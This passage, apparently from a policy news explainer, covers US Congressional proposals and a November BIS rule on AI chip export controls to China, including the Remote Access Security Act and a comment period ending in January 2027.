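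Congress has considered tighter rules than BIS has adopted. In 2025 the Senate voted to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped the measure from the final defence bill. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write control over cloud access into law, and a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block individual chip sales to China. In early December 2026 lawmakers were again weighing stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun. The November rule could also change, as BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and the definition of linked data centres.
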